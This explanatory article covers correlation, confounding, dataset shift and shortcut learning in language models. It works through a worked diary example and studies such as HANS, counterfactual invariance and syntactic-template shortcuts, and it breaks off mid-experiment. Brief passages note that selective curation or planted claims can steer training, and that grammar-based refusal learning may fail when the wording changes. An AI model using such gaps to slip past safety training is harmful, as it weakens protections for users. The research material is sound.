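# Correlation, causation and strategically selected training data in language models

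## Prediction, correlation and cause: the ideas needed

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it returns a probability for every possible next piece, and a chatbot writes by drawing one piece after another from those probabilities. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit a large collection of existing text. The model tends to learn regularities that improve its predictions, whether they reflect a cause or only the habits of whoever collected the text. Statisticians have long warned that correlation does not imply causation. Language models raise a further worry, because people choose the training text, and some of them may choose it to shape what the model does later.

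### Training by prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of making tokens. An algorithm starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often into a new unit, and repeats, so most common words end up as one token.

The first stage of training, pretraining, runs over a fixed body of text, the corpus. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that in fact comes next, and its loss there is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Training pushes down the average:

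average loss = (1/N) × the sum, over all N positions, of −log P(actual next token | preceding text)

This is a case of empirical risk minimisation, which means fitting a model to minimise its average error on a fixed dataset. The "risk" is the expected error on new cases. Nobody can compute it directly, so we use the average error on the dataset as an estimate. Cho (2024) stresses in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that this assumes the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

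For next-token prediction the best possible fit has a simple form. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, notes that a model able to represent any function whatever would reach the lowest loss by reproducing the corpus's own frequencies:

P(token | context) = (number of times the token follows the context) / (number of times the context occurs)

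If a phrase occurs 100 times in a corpus and "cream" follows it 77 times, the best prediction gives "cream" a probability of 0.77. Izzo compared such corpus frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, an openly published family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on sequences from their training corpus. For a fifth of the sequences, the two differed by at most 0.0056 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Agreement generally improved with larger models and longer training, though predictions for a long tail of sequences stayed far off. The sample over-represents recurring sequences by design, so it doesn't show how common such close agreement is in ordinary text. If a context never occurs in the corpus, the ratio of counts is undefined because its denominator is zero. This is true of most prompts of any real length, and a model's predictions for them depend on how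 the network extends the patterns it has fitted elsewhere.

Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset, typically instructions paired with good responses (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The objective hardly changes, because the algorithm still raises the probability of the tokens in the training data.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the standard version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, developers fit a second model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip this stage for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the answer, and reward correct answers directly.

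### Correlation and confounding

Two quantities correlate when knowing the value of one gives information about the other. Statisticians often reserve the word for linear association and call the general case "dependence", but the two coincide for yes-or-no quantities such as those below. Correlation is symmetric, but A can cause B without B causing A.

In a hypothetical town, half of all days are sunny. Residents wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of dull ones. They buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of dull ones, whatever they are wearing. They record their clothes and purchases in diaries, but never the weather.

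Since sunny and dull days are equally common, 80% of the days with shorts are sunny. Hence

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.77

The vertical bar means "given". On days with long trousers the proportions reverse, and the probability is 0.38. A model that fits these diaries well will therefore assign ice cream a probability of 0.77 when an entry begins with shorts and 0.38 when it begins with trousers.

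Someone who can see the clothes but not the sky should use exactly these numbers. Cho makes the same point with photographs of birds in a forest. Photographers usually catch a bird while it is perched, so a branch near the bottom of the picture is good evidence of a bird, which helps when leaves hide most of the animal. This is a sound way to predict birds in forest photographs, but it becomes unreliable indoors, where there is no branch.

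The weather in the example is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. Researchers draw such situations as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

shorts ← sun → ice cream

Sunny weather leads people both to wear shorts and to eat ice cream, so each predicts the other even though neither causes the other. Preference data can contain the same pattern. According to Cho, an answer's style, such as its length, affects both how the answer reads and how highly a human rater scores it, so a model trained on the ratings can learn to favour long answers whether or not they are better.

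A lack of correlation does not rule out causation either. A cause may have no correlation with its effect if it acts through two routes that cancel. For example, a drug might raise blood pressure through one organ and lower it equally through another.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose an ice cream seller reads the diaries, notices the gap between 0.38 and 0.77, and starts handing out free shorts. Handing out shorts is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X). P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X occurs without intervention, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody imposes X on every case.

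On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the chosen variable and leaves the rest alone, an operation that *Causality, mediation and time* describes, after Pearl, as surgery. Once the seller decides who wears shorts, the sun no longer does. The arrow from sun to ice cream remains, so people go on buying according to the weather:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575

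That is the base rate, the share of all days on which residents bought ice cream before the campaign gave away any clothes, so the campaign has no effect on how often they buy it.

Cho writes the two quantities so that the difference between them is a single factor. Both average the chance of ice cream over the two kinds of weather. The observational one also multiplies each kind by P(shorts | weather) / P(shorts), that is, by how much commoner shorts are in that weather than overall. For sunny days the factor is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and for dull days 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4:

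- seeing: 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.77
- doing: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575

The gap between observing and forcing widens as clothes follow the weather more closely. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which X and Y both copy a hidden cause that is present with probability p. Someone who observes X can be certain of Y, but forcing X leaves the probability of Y at p.

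Even a cleverer reader could not have worked out 0.575 from the diaries without outside information. Suppose that in a neighbouring town clothes do affect appetite. People there wear shorts on half of all days, and buy ice cream with probability 0.77 in shorts and 0.38 in trousers, whatever the weather. The frequencies in the two towns' diaries are identical, so no number of further entries would help anyone tell the towns apart. Yet free shorts would raise sales to 0.77 in the neighbouring town and leave them at 0.575 in the first.

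Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states this as a general principle: "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption". A distribution describes how things vary together under present conditions, but contains no information on how it would change if those conditions did. Pearl argues that even confounding has no purely statistical definition. Defining a confounder as "a variable that correlates with both X and Y" would wrongly include variables through which X affects Y. For example, if a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure correlates with both the drug and strokes but is not a confounder.

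The seller could settle this with an experiment. If a coin toss each morning decides who gets shorts, clothing no longer depends on the weather, and the seller can measure the effect of shorts on sales directly from the sales figures. Diaries that mention the weather would also be enough, if we also assume that weather is the only confounder. A language model's pretraining corpus is a fixed record of what people wrote, and the model runs no experiments during pretraining, which is one reason researchers dispute how much such training can teach it about causes.

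### When conditions change

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come, in this case the mix of days in the first town. Inputs from any other distribution are out of distribution. Write X for what the model sees and Y for what it predicts (for a language model, the context and the next token). Two kinds of change matter most:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes, so some inputs become commoner and others rarer, while P(Y | X) stays as it was. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this the "pure" case and uses the broader term for any change in P(X).
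- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now goes with different outcomes.

In label shift, a related kind of shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but each outcome still produces the same evidence. Cho's example is a program trained in the winter of 2021 to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms and still used in 2024. The disease causes the same cough as before, but far fewer coughing people have it, so the program overestimates how likely they are to be infected.

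The diaries allow several changes of this sort. Each row below gives the true probability of ice cream on a day with shorts. The model from the first town always returns 0.77 for such a day.

| Situation | Sunny days | Days with shorts | P(ice cream given shorts) | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 50% | 50% | 0.77 | – |
| Greyer town, same habits | 6% | 24% | 0.38 | P(X) and P(Y given X) |
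| First town, residents wear shorts mainly on dull days | 50% | 50% | 0.38 | P(Y given X) only |
| First town, a coin toss decides who wears shorts | 50% | 50% | 0.575 | P(Y given X) only |

In the greyer town only 20% of the days with shorts are sunny, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.38. Shorts are also rarer there, so the inputs and what they predict both change. The next row shows concept shift alone. Shorts are as common as before, so a check on the inputs would find no problem, but the model's figure is double the true one. The last row shows the seller's intervention run as an experiment. This is also concept shift, because acting on a variable that had only been observed is a departure from the training distribution.

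The classification depends on which variables the model observes. If the diaries recorded the weather, the input would be clothes and weather together, and the probability of ice cream would be 0.9 on every sunny day and 0.25 on every dull one, in all four rows. Each change would then be covariate shift, and the probabilities given by a model that had fitted those two numbers would stay correct. The buying habits stayed the same, but a hidden confounder changed its frequency or its relationship to clothes. A learner that doesn't observe the confounder can't distinguish this from a change in buying habits.

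Even then, the training data has to contain every combination. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measures of concept shift have no definite value for inputs that never occur in training, because the training data doesn't determine P(Y | X) for those inputs. If nobody in the first town had ever worn shorts on a dull day, the diaries would not determine a figure for such a day.

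No learner can be safe against every concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, since the change happens outside the learning procedure and only new examples can reveal it. Cho gives a short proof that every learner fails under some shift. Any training distribution can be reversed, so that an outcome with probability 0.77 now has probability 0.23. The better a model has learned the original distribution, the worse it does on the reversed one, where a model that had learned nothing and always answered 0.5 would do better. Claims that a model is reliable therefore have to be limited to specified changes.

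In the table, the weather or the residents change the figure. Changing the record can also change it, even if the town stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a hypothetical network that is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs but ends up classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, because most of the cows in the collection stood in pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The photographers didn't mean to mislead anyone, but the selection can also be deliberate. Izzo's ratio depends only on which entries the corpus contains, so someone with an aim can change the number that training drives the model towards by keeping some diary pages and discarding others, even if every remaining page is true.

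## Spurious correlations and shortcuts in text models

When a network labels green landscapes as cows, most people would say it has learned a spurious correlation. But researchers use the phrase in several senses, and which regularities in a dataset are worth worrying about depends on the sense used.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a confounder. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers and found very few that rely on this definition. Researchers more often ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds for new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it does harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. For example, the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of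 the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help predict the tides.

### One review, three definitions

Suppose the reviewers on a restaurant website like pizza and dislike sushi, an example adapted from *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022). Their pizza reviews are 80% positive and their sushi reviews are 20% positive. Someone trains a model on the site's reviews to label them as positive or negative. In the review "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label.

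Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) would call both correlations spurious, because *Competency Problems* counts any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. They argue that in a task meant to test understanding of language, no single word should carry information about the label. If there are two labels, P(positive | word) should be 0.5 for every word. They call a task with this property a competency problem. "Amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review or after "not", and a competent reader works out the sentiment from all the words together. On this view, the word's usual association with praise is a fact about how people write reviews.

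Gardner and colleagues also show how a small bias in data collection produces such a link. Imagine that "amazing" starts out equally common in positive and negative sentences. Whenever a collector draws a negative sentence containing it, they discard that sentence with probability r and draw again. For each positive sentence that gets through, only 1 − r negative ones do, so

P(positive | amazing) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

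With r = 0.5 the result is 0.67. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the figure back to 0.5, but it does make the bias easier to detect. To find biased words, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect without bias. If 55% of a word's occurrences are in positive texts, z is 1 for a word that occurs 100 times and 10 for a word that occurs 10,000 times. Very common words can therefore fail the test on a slight imbalance.

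Many researchers would call a correlation spurious only if it fails in other settings. On a second website, where the reviewers prefer sushi, "pizza" predicts a negative label and "amazing" still predicts a positive one, so only the link with "pizza" is spurious by this standard. The standard is close to what a user of the model cares about, but the result depends on which settings one considers. If pizza lovers write the reviews on every site the developers can find, the developers will see no sign in the data that the correlation is fragile. Even the link with "amazing" holds only while sarcasm and negation stay fairly rare.

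**Sensitivity to an irrelevant change.** Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a test that engineers already use, which is to change a part of the input that shouldn't matter and see whether the prediction moves. Let Z be the part that shouldn't matter, here the dish. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

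f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A sentiment model's score should not change when only the food named in a review changes (strictly, except in cases with probability zero). A model that gives "The sushi was amazing" a lower score than "The pizza was amazing" fails this condition. A good model's score should change when "amazing" is replaced with "greasy", because that changes whether the review is positive.

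This definition applies to the model, whereas the other two apply to the data. It also requires someone to choose Z. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews and changes its prediction when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler". The names indicate the film's genre, and Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether genre is fair to use.

Invariance can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and its developers decide that the reviewer's sentiment shouldn't matter. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. An invariant model can't use any detail that results from enthusiasm, even if using it would improve predictions on every website.

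Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict helpfulness from Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They selected the training data so that sentiment and helpfulness matched in only 30% of cases, which meant that positive reviews were usually unhelpful and negative ones usually helpful. The model came to rely on sentiment, and it did worse than guessing when tested on reviews where the two matched in 80% of cases. Training methods that penalise this dependence reduced the loss of accuracy, but made the model slightly less accurate on reviews like those in the training data.

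### Why the definitions come apart

"Pizza" already shows that a word can predict the label without affecting it. Eisenstein points out that the reverse can happen too. Consider a dataset in which these four reviews are equally common:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | negative |

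Consider a dataset of four reviews that pair "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing". Each of these words occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one. No single word correlates with the label, so the dataset passes the test in *Competency Problems*. Yet swapping "was" for "wasn't", or "delicious" for "disappointing", always reverses the label.

Such a perfect balance almost never occurs in real text. Positive reviews would have to contain negation exactly as often as negative ones, and reviewers would have to write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". The number of such conditions grows with the number of ways to build a sentence. Nearly every word will therefore correlate with the label to some degree, and a criterion that rules out all these correlations gives little help in deciding which to remove.

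Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowledge of the task. The correlations to look for are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label, on a plausible account of how the text was produced. Someone has to supply that account. They might know, for example, that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are, even if some actors mostly appear in good films. Word frequencies don't contain this information, for the same reason that the diaries in the shorts example couldn't show how free shorts would affect sales.

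This argument is persuasive if the goal is a reliable model. Gardner and colleagues instead want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. From here on, a spurious correlation means a regularity that helps prediction on the training data but does not hold when circumstances change. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on in place of the intended feature.

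### Annotation artefacts and the HANS test

Much of the early work on shortcuts in text concerned natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build MNLI, a large dataset for the task, researchers asked workers to write sentences to fit a given label. Workers often wrote contradictions using words such as "not", so a model can predict that label from negation in the second sentence while ignoring the first. Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for such traces of how people produced a dataset.

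Gardner and colleagues applied their test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. "Nobody" appears almost exclusively in contradictions. The test also picked out words that few people would suspect, such as "for" and "to", which are slightly too common in neutral examples. To find out whether such words affect a trained model, they gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 least tied. The model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a word may have less influence inside a full sentence.

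Another shortcut in MNLI is lexical overlap. If the second sentence reuses the words of the first, "entailment" is usually a good guess. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test set that includes many pairs for which this guess is wrong. For instance, "The judge thanked the baker" doesn't imply "The baker thanked the judge", although the words are identical. Models that scored well on MNLI's test questions did badly on these pairs. In a 2022 review, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues judged that reliance on artefacts had significantly harmed models' performance on unfamiliar inputs.

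Exposing the problem took a purpose-built test because developers usually set aside a random fifth or so of a dataset for testing, and any shortcut that works in the training data also works in that portion. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about datasets for detecting fake news and sarcasm, where the length of a text can predict the label, and recommends also testing on a separately collected dataset.

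A correlation in the data doesn't always become a shortcut in the model. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this doesn't show whether a particular model uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test this by having one language model rewrite examples to remove a suspicious pattern while preserving the relationship between the two sentences. Another language model checks the result, and they then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns they had found in MNLI. RoBERTa, a later model with much the same design, relied on six, and did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction. The sentiment data also contained correlations, but they found none that the models exploited.

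*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the answer from those that are relevant but not enough to determine it. When judging whether one sentence implies another, a double exclamation mark is the first kind and lexical overlap is the second. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, features of the second kind remained easy to read from a network's internal state even after the researchers had removed their correlation with the label. Negation is similar to lexical overlap, since a model has to register it to interpret "wasn't delicious" but makes a mistake if it treats negation as sufficient evidence by itself.

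### Which feature a model adopts

If two features predict the label equally well throughout the training data, a model can reach the same training loss with either. The data don't determine what the model should do when the features predict different labels, but in practice its behavior is far from random.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features and made one more available by amplifying its contribution to the input. When each feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less accurate. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units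 was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a network likewise favoured the larger shape.

A feature's availability depends partly on its simplicity. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks tend to learn simpler features before more complex ones. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when two features are redundant, a network usually favours the one that was easier to decode from it before training, sometimes over a more predictive feature. Frequency also seems to help. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a feature's prevalence in the dataset affected how strongly networks represented it. Those networks were trained to compute several features at once, so the result is only indirect evidence about which feature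 a network will use to predict a label.

A language model has already learned many features before it is fine-tuned. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature: how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data offers for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to training by reward. A model can favour one reading of ambiguous data even without further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that when the examples in a prompt fitted both sentiment and topic, GPT-3 tended to continue as though the task were about sentiment.

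A recent experiment measured this competition directly for text. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two categories called only X and Y. All the X passages were computer code with Spanish text, and all the Y passages were English prose. Then they tested the model on the two missing combinations:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
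| English | test | training, label Y |

A model that had learned to recognise code would have labelled English code X and Spanish prose Y. The fine-tuned model gave the opposite labels because it sorted the passages by language. Someone who wanted a code detector would still have seen excellent results on any test passages that resembled the training data.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 37 properties of text, including formality, negation, flattery and the presence of a planted word, and covered 663 pairs. For each pair they measured a margin, the average log-odds with which the classifier followed one property over the other on the test passages. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. They could then give every property a single number, its feature strength, such that

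margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

When two properties of a text are correlated in the training data, each can be given a strength, much like a chess rating, to predict which one a classifier will learn. With strengths fitted to all the other pairs, the formula correctly predicted the result for a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, which makes it harder to train a classifier to detect them. If the lies in the training set also differ from the true statements in tone, the classifier will probably learn the tone. One test passage claimed that clockwork engines under the Atlantic caused the tides, and a classifier trained on such data still sorted it by its flat, unemotional style.

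Feature strength is a useful summary, but it changes with the training method, and for some pairs of features the result also depends on which values go together. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. Results were unstable when the two features were nearly equal in strength, and in about 40% of those runs the model gave the same answer to almost every passage. AI agents did most of the work. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that the overall picture is right at around 80%. The central result fits well with the earlier work on availability.

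### Grammar tied to subject matter

Models can use grammar as a shortcut, as well as words, length or style. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a sentence by its syntactic template, which is its sequence of parts of speech. If questions about geography usually share a template in the training data, a model can learn to treat that template as a sign that a question is about geography. They found that a model could answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

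They tested this under controlled conditions using pairs of related items from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of relationship had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, so that only the grammar distinguished one kind of sentence from another. For example, a place might be "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly published family of language models, on 21,606 such examples, using versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each with and without earlier training to follow instructions.

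At test time they presented the pairs both in their usual template and in one that belonged to another subject. Across the six models, average accuracy on the original wording fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when the template changed, a loss of 0.51. They also varied the words. These are the results for the largest model with instruction training:

| Wording | Usual template | Another subject's template | Change |
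|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| Opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 | −0.37 |
| Random words, same grammar | 0.13 | 0.24 | +0.11 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same, which suggests that the model made little use of the sentence's claim about the pair. Random words destroyed performance, however, so grammar alone wasn't enough. Larger models handled paraphrases better in the usual setting, but they still performed worse when the template changed.

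The experiment shows clearly that models learn a link between grammar and subject, but it is less clear whether the resulting answers are mistakes. One model, given a vague sentence about Catalonia in the template for "is an instance of", answered "province" where the scoring required "Spain". In training, that template had always called for a category, and nothing else in the sentence indicated that the question was about a country. Some of the "opposites" are also doubtful, since to "lack a superficial detachment" is more or less to be attached.

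Shaib and colleagues then tested released models with prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks built from fixed templates. For each item, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words in both kinds of template with synonyms. On a task that asks for the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. Its accuracy also barely changed on a natural language inference task, from 0.84 to 0.81, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had memorised the answers.

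These checks are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Part of the gap comes from sorting templates by whether the model succeeds with them, since a prompt that fails will often fail again, for whatever reason, when a word is replaced with a synonym. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative. They also tested no reasoning models. If the effect is general, it also matters for safety training, because a model that has learned to refuse partly based on the grammatical form of the harmful requests in its training data may refuse less reliably when the form changes.

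## What a model trained on text can learn about causes

A language model may learn more than correlations even though it is pretrained on a fixed body of text, because that text includes reports of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and warnings about confounding as well as observations. Researchers disagree about how much causal knowledge a model gains this way, and about whether it uses that knowledge when someone asks for a decision rather than a description.

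Causal confusion occurs when a model treats a correlate as a cause. The error is hard to detect until one occurs without the other. For example, hot weather leads people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, so a model that treats shorts as the cause of ice cream sales can predict sales well until a seller tries to increase them by handing out shorts.

### Why more text might not help

By 2022, developers had found that language models improved steadily with more parameters, more text and more computing power, and many expected to reach very capable systems this way. Some safety researchers answered that a model could keep growing on this recipe and remain causally confused. Their argument has four premises:

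1. The corpus leaves out variables that influence what it records, so some confounders stay hidden from the model.
2. The model learns from a fixed record and can't act on the world to see what changes.
3. Training favours any regularity that lowers the average loss, including those that hidden confounders produce, and more text of the same kind doesn't remove them.
4. People then use the model to give advice or take actions, which changes the conditions under which the regularities held.

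If all four hold, the model will treat some correlates as causes and give bad advice about them.

The argument's mathematics is meant to show that more varied text would not solve the problem. In the diaries, the best prediction for a day with shorts depends on how often such days are sunny. An informal version of the argument mistakenly uses the overall frequency of sun, which gives the effect of handing out shorts rather than the best prediction. The conclusion still holds after the correction, because how often days with shorts are sunny also depends on the climate, so no single prediction is right everywhere.

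Suppose someone merges equal numbers of diary entries from the first town, where the share of sunny days among days with shorts is 0.77, and the greyer town, where it is 0.38. The best fit to the merged diaries is about 0.65, which is wrong for both towns even though both are in the training data. The model would be right only if the merged diaries had the same share as the place where people will use it, and a more varied collection may be further from that share than a narrow one.

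Labels that name the town would let a model learn the two figures separately, which would correct its forecasts for towns in the data. But the figure for the first town would still be 0.77, and the seller who wants to know about free shorts needs 0.575. Labels help with decisions only if somebody also uses them to work out which relationships stay the same from town to town and why. The argument's proponents overstate the value of labels when they treat them as the one thing missing.

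### Hidden variables and informative context

One objection to this argument is that the confounders may not be hidden, because a model can infer them from the text. A diary entry that never mentions the weather may still mention sunscreen, an open window or a queue at the lake. A network can combine such hints to estimate the weather, even if no one has told it that weather exists. Its predictions would then differ between the two towns in the right way, without a label. A model can also often guess the source of a passage from its style or layout.

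Proponents reply that a model can propose a hidden variable but can't confirm from a fixed record that it is the right one. The geneticist Gregor Mendel, for example, inferred hereditary factors that nobody could see at the time, but he inferred them from patterns in his own experiments, in which he chose which pea plants to cross.

The reply is too strict about forecasting, since a model only needs to have learned that sunscreen and open windows go together, not that the sun causes both. It is right about decisions, because the diaries can't establish that the weather is the only confounder.

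The seriousness of the problem depends on how much relevant information can't be inferred from the text. This is a great deal for a one-line diary entry, but it may be very little for a long case report with a patient's history, test results and the doctor's reasoning.

### Causal knowledge in the text itself

The corpus also contains many plain statements about causes, such as that the moon causes the tides and that causes come before effects, as well as whole textbooks on confounding. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never run a trial. They learned it passively, by reading it or hearing it from somebody, and we still consider them capable of causal knowledge. There is no obvious reason to hold a language model to a higher standard.

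One answer is that people, unlike a model trained on text, learn what a cause is from experiments before they read anything. Infants drop things, push things and test their parents' limits. This answer is plausible for simple physics, but less so for a relationship between three variables that holds only on average. In such cases, people routinely infer causes from correlations until someone teaches them not to. The modern understanding of confounding took centuries to develop, and nearly everyone who has it learned it from teachers and books.

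A better answer separates what a model writes about causes from how it produces its other outputs. A model has to produce sentences about confounding to predict a textbook chapter on the subject, but it doesn't have to apply them to the next diary entry. Applying them there would raise its loss, because 0.77 is the right prediction for an entry that begins with shorts. Proponents of the argument accept that models will learn to imitate causal discussion, which takes some causal reasoning, but they doubt that models use that knowledge to compute answers to other questions.

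A model that learns causes by reading also takes over the mistakes in what it reads, including false claims that somebody has planted there.

### Compression

Another objection is that training favours explanations that cover many patterns at once, because a network has a limited number of parameters and can't store every pattern separately. Sunny weather explains why shorts, ice cream, sunscreen and crowded beaches appear together. The idea that shorts cause people to eat ice cream explains only one of these correlations, so the others need separate explanations. As the corpus grows, confused explanations should take up more and more of the network's capacity compared with true ones, and different confusions may cancel out.

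This is speculative, as its defenders admit. It is also in tension with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks sometimes rely more on a feature that is easy to extract than on one that predicts better. But even if compression puts the correct causal structure into the network, that structure implies the correlation between shorts and ice cream. The model would therefore still use the correlation for predictions, and compression alone would not make it answer differently when a shopkeeper asks what to do.

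### Training on the results of actions

The remaining objection is that developers can keep training a model after pretraining. A causally confused model will fail when it starts to act, and further training on those failures can correct it. Proponents of the original argument regard this as the most important uncertainty. They worry that if the further training again fits the model to recorded data, it may only replace the old correlation with one that happens to hold in the new setting. They also worry that some changes may happen too fast for developers to correct the model before the damage occurs.

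A model that has to predict what follows its own actions is learning P(X | do(A)), where A is the action and X is what follows. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* predicts that continual training of this kind will drive further progress.

Training practice has moved in this direction since 2022, because models that train on checkable tasks learn from the results of their own attempts. In programming, a model can run a very large number of small experiments by changing a line and checking whether the test passes. This undermines the second premise for software and similar work, but less so for medicine or economic policy, where nobody lets a model run trials on the population during training and the model still depends on what others have written.

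### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, intervention covers what would happen if somebody acted, and counterfactuals cover what would have happened had things gone differently. In 2018 he argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever that property is.

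Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that a model can learn passively without seeing only observational data. The experimental results in a scientific paper come from interventions, and they are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. A corpus with trial reports and accounts of how programmers tracked down a bug therefore contains interventions and their outcomes.

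They also point out that a model can learn a method as well as facts. If it learns from examples how to run experiments and act on the results, it can use the method on a system that isn't in the training data. The passive learner still needs to act, but it can act after training.

They tested this with a small network in an artificial world of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph with new strengths for its arrows. The agent had five steps in which it could set a variable to 4 or −4 and watch the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. During training, the network only learned to predict an expert's moves, without acting itself. The expert set each variable in turn, worked out the graph and then chose the best action.

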